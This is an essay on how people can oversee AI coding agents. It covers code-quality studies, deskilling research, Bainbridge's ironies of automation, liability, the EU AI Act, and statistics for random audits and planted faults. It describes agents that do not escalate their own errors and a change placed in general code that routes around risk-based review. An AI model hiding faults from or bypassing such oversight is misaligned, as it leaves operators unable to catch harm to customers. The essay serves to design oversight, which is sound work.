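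In the first month, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube rose by 30% and the total complexity of the code, a measure of how hard it is to follow, rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Duplicated code didn't increase significantly.

Most of this happened because the projects now contained more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects, which suggests that the AI's code was harder to follow.

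Warnings and complexity also seemed to slow later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed vanished. In the researchers' model, complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Projects whose developers kept updating the configuration files, a sign that they were still using Cursor, continued to add code faster.

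The tools in this study are now old, and volunteers on open-source projects may test less than a company would. The outcomes are also indirect measures of quality, since a warning doesn't prove there is a fault and complicated code can be correct. But an agent can run the same programs that count the warnings, and could fix many of them before anyone merges the change.

Later research on more independent agents found a similar pattern. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reported meaningful speed gains only in projects new to AI tools, while complexity and warnings rose whether or not a project had used AI before. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) puts those increases at about 39% for complexity and 18% for warnings. It also found that quality declined less in projects that kept written instructions for their agents alongside the code.

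That result is more encouraging than the tests in which instruction files made no significant difference to how many tasks agents completed. Both results can be right, because an agent may complete the same number of tasks and still write tidier code. Teams that write such instructions may also be more careful in other ways, so the files may be only part of the reason for the better result.

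## Which tasks need a human operator

Amazon responded to its outages partly by having more people approve changes. When agents write the code, people can also write down what the program must do, try out the result, or look after the program once customers are using it.

### One payment change, five jobs

The online shop sends each card payment to an outside payment company and waits ten seconds for an answer. If none arrives, the shop cancels the order. The owner wants to stop losing these sales, so an agent writes a 300-line change that sends the payment request again. This usually works, but sometimes the payment company has already taken the money and its answer got lost, so the second request charges the customer twice. A correct version would give both requests the same reference number so that the payment company could recognise the repeat. The agent's tests all pass because the simulated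 payment company they use never takes money without answering.

Someone who reads every change at 200 lines an hour would need about an hour and a half for this one. The code looks sensible, and the fault is an omission. Whether a reader asks about the reference number probably depends on whether they have worked with payments.

Reading only the risky changes takes much less time, and changes to payments should rank among the riskiest. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a tool at Uber that estimates the impact of each change and encourages developers to take extra care with risky ones. Meta's RADAR also sends riskier changes to people. But the agent might put the retry in general code that the shop uses to contact every outside service, including its address lookup. The change then doesn't modify any payment files, so the person who knows about payments may never see it.

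The owner of the specification could write the rule "no customer pays twice for one order, even if a message gets lost". Writing it before any code exists takes knowledge of the business and some imagination, but agents can then test this change and every later one against it. Laughing Meme's *socialize the plan* (2026) says that people who work with agents already spend most of their time on planning. Criticizing a plan also wastes little work, because an agent can quickly produce a new diff. The danger is leaving something out, because the faulty program would satisfy a specification that says only "send the payment again after ten seconds".

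Checking behaviour means buying something with a test card. An ordinary purchase goes through, and the tester will see two charges only after setting the simulated payment company to take the money without replying. The programmer Beck, in *party of one for code review*, wants a check that tells him "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?" He also wants to know whether the code is still easy to change, which nobody can learn by using the program.

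The last job is to watch the running system and take over when it fails. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and the confirmation for one payment in 1,000 is lost after the customer is charged, the retry will charge two customers a day twice. The usual charts would show an improvement, because fewer orders fail. A computer can find the fault by comparing charges with orders each night. A person then has to decide whether to switch off the retry, and has to find out who paid twice and deal with those customers.

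| Job | What the person needs | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every change | Time and knowledge of the code | Hours that grow with the agents' output | The faulty code looks right |
| Approving risky changes | Good judgement and a reliable way to sort changes | Careful reading of a small share | A dangerous change looks safe |
| Owning the specification | Knowledge of the business and its users | Thought in advance, then upkeep | Nobody thinks of a rule |
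| Checking behaviour | Curiosity about unusual cases | Setting up realistic tests | The fault appears only in rare conditions |
| Watching and taking over | A working knowledge of the system and authority to stop it | Someone on call, and regular practice | The person is out of practice, or the harm is already done |

An operator would probably achieve more by spending an hour on the rule about paying twice than by spending an hour and a half reading the diff. But no set of rules is complete, so the shop also needs someone who can take over, and keeping a person ready for that is hard.

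### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty in factories and aircraft. Designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. Operators then mostly watch the system and have to take over when it fails.

By then the operator may have lost the necessary skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own mistake. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called in during an emergency has no time for that. An emergency also needs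 more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

Watching doesn't keep people in practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. The shop's retry could similarly hide a gradual decline in the payment company's service.

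The newsletter Product Picnic quotes a 1984 account by Finegold of a circuit designer whose software lays out almost a whole circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The designer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. An AI agent that gets stuck after writing 2,000 lines of code is a more recent example of the same difficulty.

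Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to outages than to code review, because a pull request can wait while someone studies it, whereas the operators she described might have minutes or seconds. She would have a machine stop a process when stopping it is simple and inexpensive, and that advice suits software well. The shop could switch off the retry automatically as soon as charges outnumber orders, which would give a person more time to sort out the refunds.

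Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software team could similarly fix some bugs by hand and rehearse failures on a copy of the system. Both take working time, which a manager may find hard to justify when the agents are doing well.

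### What happens to programmers' skills

Applied to programming, Bainbridge's argument implies that people who let AI write their code won't learn the skills they need to check it, and that people who already have those skills will lose them. There is now reasonable evidence for the first prediction.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need when an agent's program fails. This is probably because the unassisted group ran into more errors and had to fix them. AI didn't make people significantly faster, although four of the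 26 without it ran out of time and everyone with it finished.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it how the code worked, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the two who asked questions might have learned more whichever method they used.

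The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is very different from today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because people have to think less about what to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by having 54 students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, its former users did only slightly better, and that advantage seemed to come from starting with a more complete game.

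*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the most relevant test for verification. The 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. They then looked for planted faults in both pieces and in a third they had never seen.

| Code searched | Planted faults found | Average time | Wrong reports |
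|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 3 of 127 |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 4 of 116 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 17 of 134 |

Someone who reviews an agent's change is in roughly the third position. The participants knew that the code contained faults, each piece was a single function, and the faults were simple slips such as a reversed condition, but they still missed a third of them. Using AI saved about ten minutes of programming and made the later search for faults only 30 seconds longer, which is worthwhile for small programs unless the extra missed faults have serious consequences. Some of the advantage of writing code alone would probably also fade with time, because participants said they found 59% of the faults in that code by remembering the original.

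Not every experiment agrees. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes a much larger set of trials, with 1,222 people, in other subjects such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

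These experiments last a few hours at most. Nobody seems to have followed experienced engineers long enough to test Bainbridge's second prediction, that they will lose the ability to debug a system they once knew well. Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, but a company may struggle to enforce it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

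### Answering for a change

The shop may need a named person responsible for its payment change even if that person finds few faults. Somebody must have the authority to stop the release, and somebody must explain to customers if they are charged twice. A person who expects to give that explanation has a good reason to insist on testing what happens when an answer is lost before the change is released. If responsibility is spread vaguely across the whole team, each member can assume that someone else has asked for the test.

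The objection is that signing off on a change without understanding it only determines who gets blamed. If an engineer has to approve 30 changes a day but has time to study only five, the company has given someone the blame without making the software safer. Product Picnic accuses executives of doing this when they order employees to use AI and then hold those employees responsible for its mistakes.

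A company can ask people to approve only what they are able to judge. Many approval rules instead ask a reviewer to confirm that 300 lines of code are correct, which most reviewers can't guarantee from reading them. For a shop's payment code, an engineer could check and defend a narrower statement: the shop has a rule against charging customers twice, the team has tested what happens when a response gets lost, and retries stop automatically if charges outnumber orders. The engineer also needs time to check these things and the authority to refuse approval.

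Software factories make it harder to assign liability. According to Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM, existing law assumes that somebody looked at the work. If an agent's subtle error breaks an access-control system, liability could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product. Even if a seller truthfully tells customers that agents wrote and tested the software and that its satisfaction score was high enough, customers have no industry standard for what score is sufficient. Contracts still carry the "as is" disclaimers that sellers used when people wrote and reviewed the code.

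The analysis suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty based on its test scenarios instead of on human inspection, but that this probably won't happen soon, because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

Stanford's claim that nobody looked at the work is slightly overstated, since StrongDM's engineers write the specifications and choose the scenarios, and could reasonably be held responsible for both. The analysis is more convincing about what happens after a failure, when there may be nobody left with the skill to find the cause. Naming a responsible person in advance doesn't help customers much if that person can't explain or repair the system.

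### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, but this isn't a general duty to review AI-written code. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations using such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

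Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list of uses as exhaustive. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and adding a human reviewer is not enough to remove a system from the high-risk class.

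Writing software isn't a listed high-risk use, so these articles don't require anyone at the shop to read its retry code. They would apply if the shop used AI to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because William Fry's *high risk ai in financial services* lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Even then, Article 14 is about overseeing the system while it runs and doesn't mention reading its source code.

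The duties haven't started yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the first date was 2 August 2026 until an amendment that took effect in July postponed it.

Lawyers have criticised the article's treatment of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, an engineer with 30 changes to approve may know about automation bias and still have no time to guard against it.

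### The errors that nobody escalates

Teams can save human time by calling a person only when the AI is unsure. Product Picnic's writer worked on a chat system like this ten years ago. When the program had no next step, it passed the conversation to an operator, who read back a few messages and got it moving again. This is harder to do with a language model, which can be wrong without showing any doubt. In Zietsman's tests, Claude never flagged the swapped fuel reserves, so it would not have called a person.

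Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious fault. They escalate the 100 changes they are least sure about, which contain 30 of the faults, and a person finds 20 of those. Another 20 faults are in the 900 changes that nobody reads. Because the person finds a serious fault in a fifth of the escalated changes, they may conclude that the agents are good at recognising their own mistakes, but reviewing those changes cannot reveal the faults in the other 900.

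The remedy is to examine some of the 900 as well, chosen at random. If a share p of them contain a serious fault, the chance that n audits find none is:

Chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the escape rate is 2%, the chance of finding no serious fault falls below 5% at 149 audits. A team that audits 149 changes and finds no serious fault can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

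That assumes the auditor never misses a fault. If the auditor finds only two-thirds of them, as Oertel's participants did in unfamiliar code, the team needs 224 audits. At half an hour each, they would take 112 hours, which is manageable over several months. Auditors should run the program and compare it with the original request before they see the AI reviewer's verdict.

Random audits work less well for rare faults. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 audits, or about 1,500 hours, even with a perfect auditor. Random audits can also miss the changes that matter most. If one change in 20 affects payments, a random sample of 149 changes will include only about seven or eight of them, so the team should sample payment changes separately and more heavily.

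### Planting faults on purpose

A team can learn more from fewer hours by planting faults and counting how many its checks catch. If the checks find a share r of the planted faults, and real faults are equally hard to find, then:

Real faults that escaped = real faults found × (1 − r) ÷ r

For example, if the team plants 100 faults and its reviewers, human and AI, catch 90 of them, and over the same period they catch 45 real faults, the estimated number of real faults missed is 45 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or five. With only 100 planted faults, the true catch rate r could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so the reviewers may have missed between about three and nine real faults.

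The weak point of planting faults is the assumption that they resemble real ones. A reversed condition is easy to plant and fairly easy to find. A fault caused by overlooking a rule is much harder to plant, because whoever plants it must first think of the rule. Putting back faults that once reached customers would be more realistic, but it would still leave out those nobody has noticed. Random audits examine what the agents actually wrote, so a team has good reason to use them alongside planted faults.

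Planted faults could also give reviewers some of the practice they lose when agents are reliable. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 500 changes, a person who reviews 20 changes a day would see a mistake like that about every five weeks. Planting one fault a week would give that person more regular practice.

Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Some distrust is useful in a reviewer, but people who keep finding fake faults may start redoing the agents' work. A planted fault could also reach customers. Practising on a copy of the shop avoids most of these problems. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. A lost response from the payment company would make a good first exercise.
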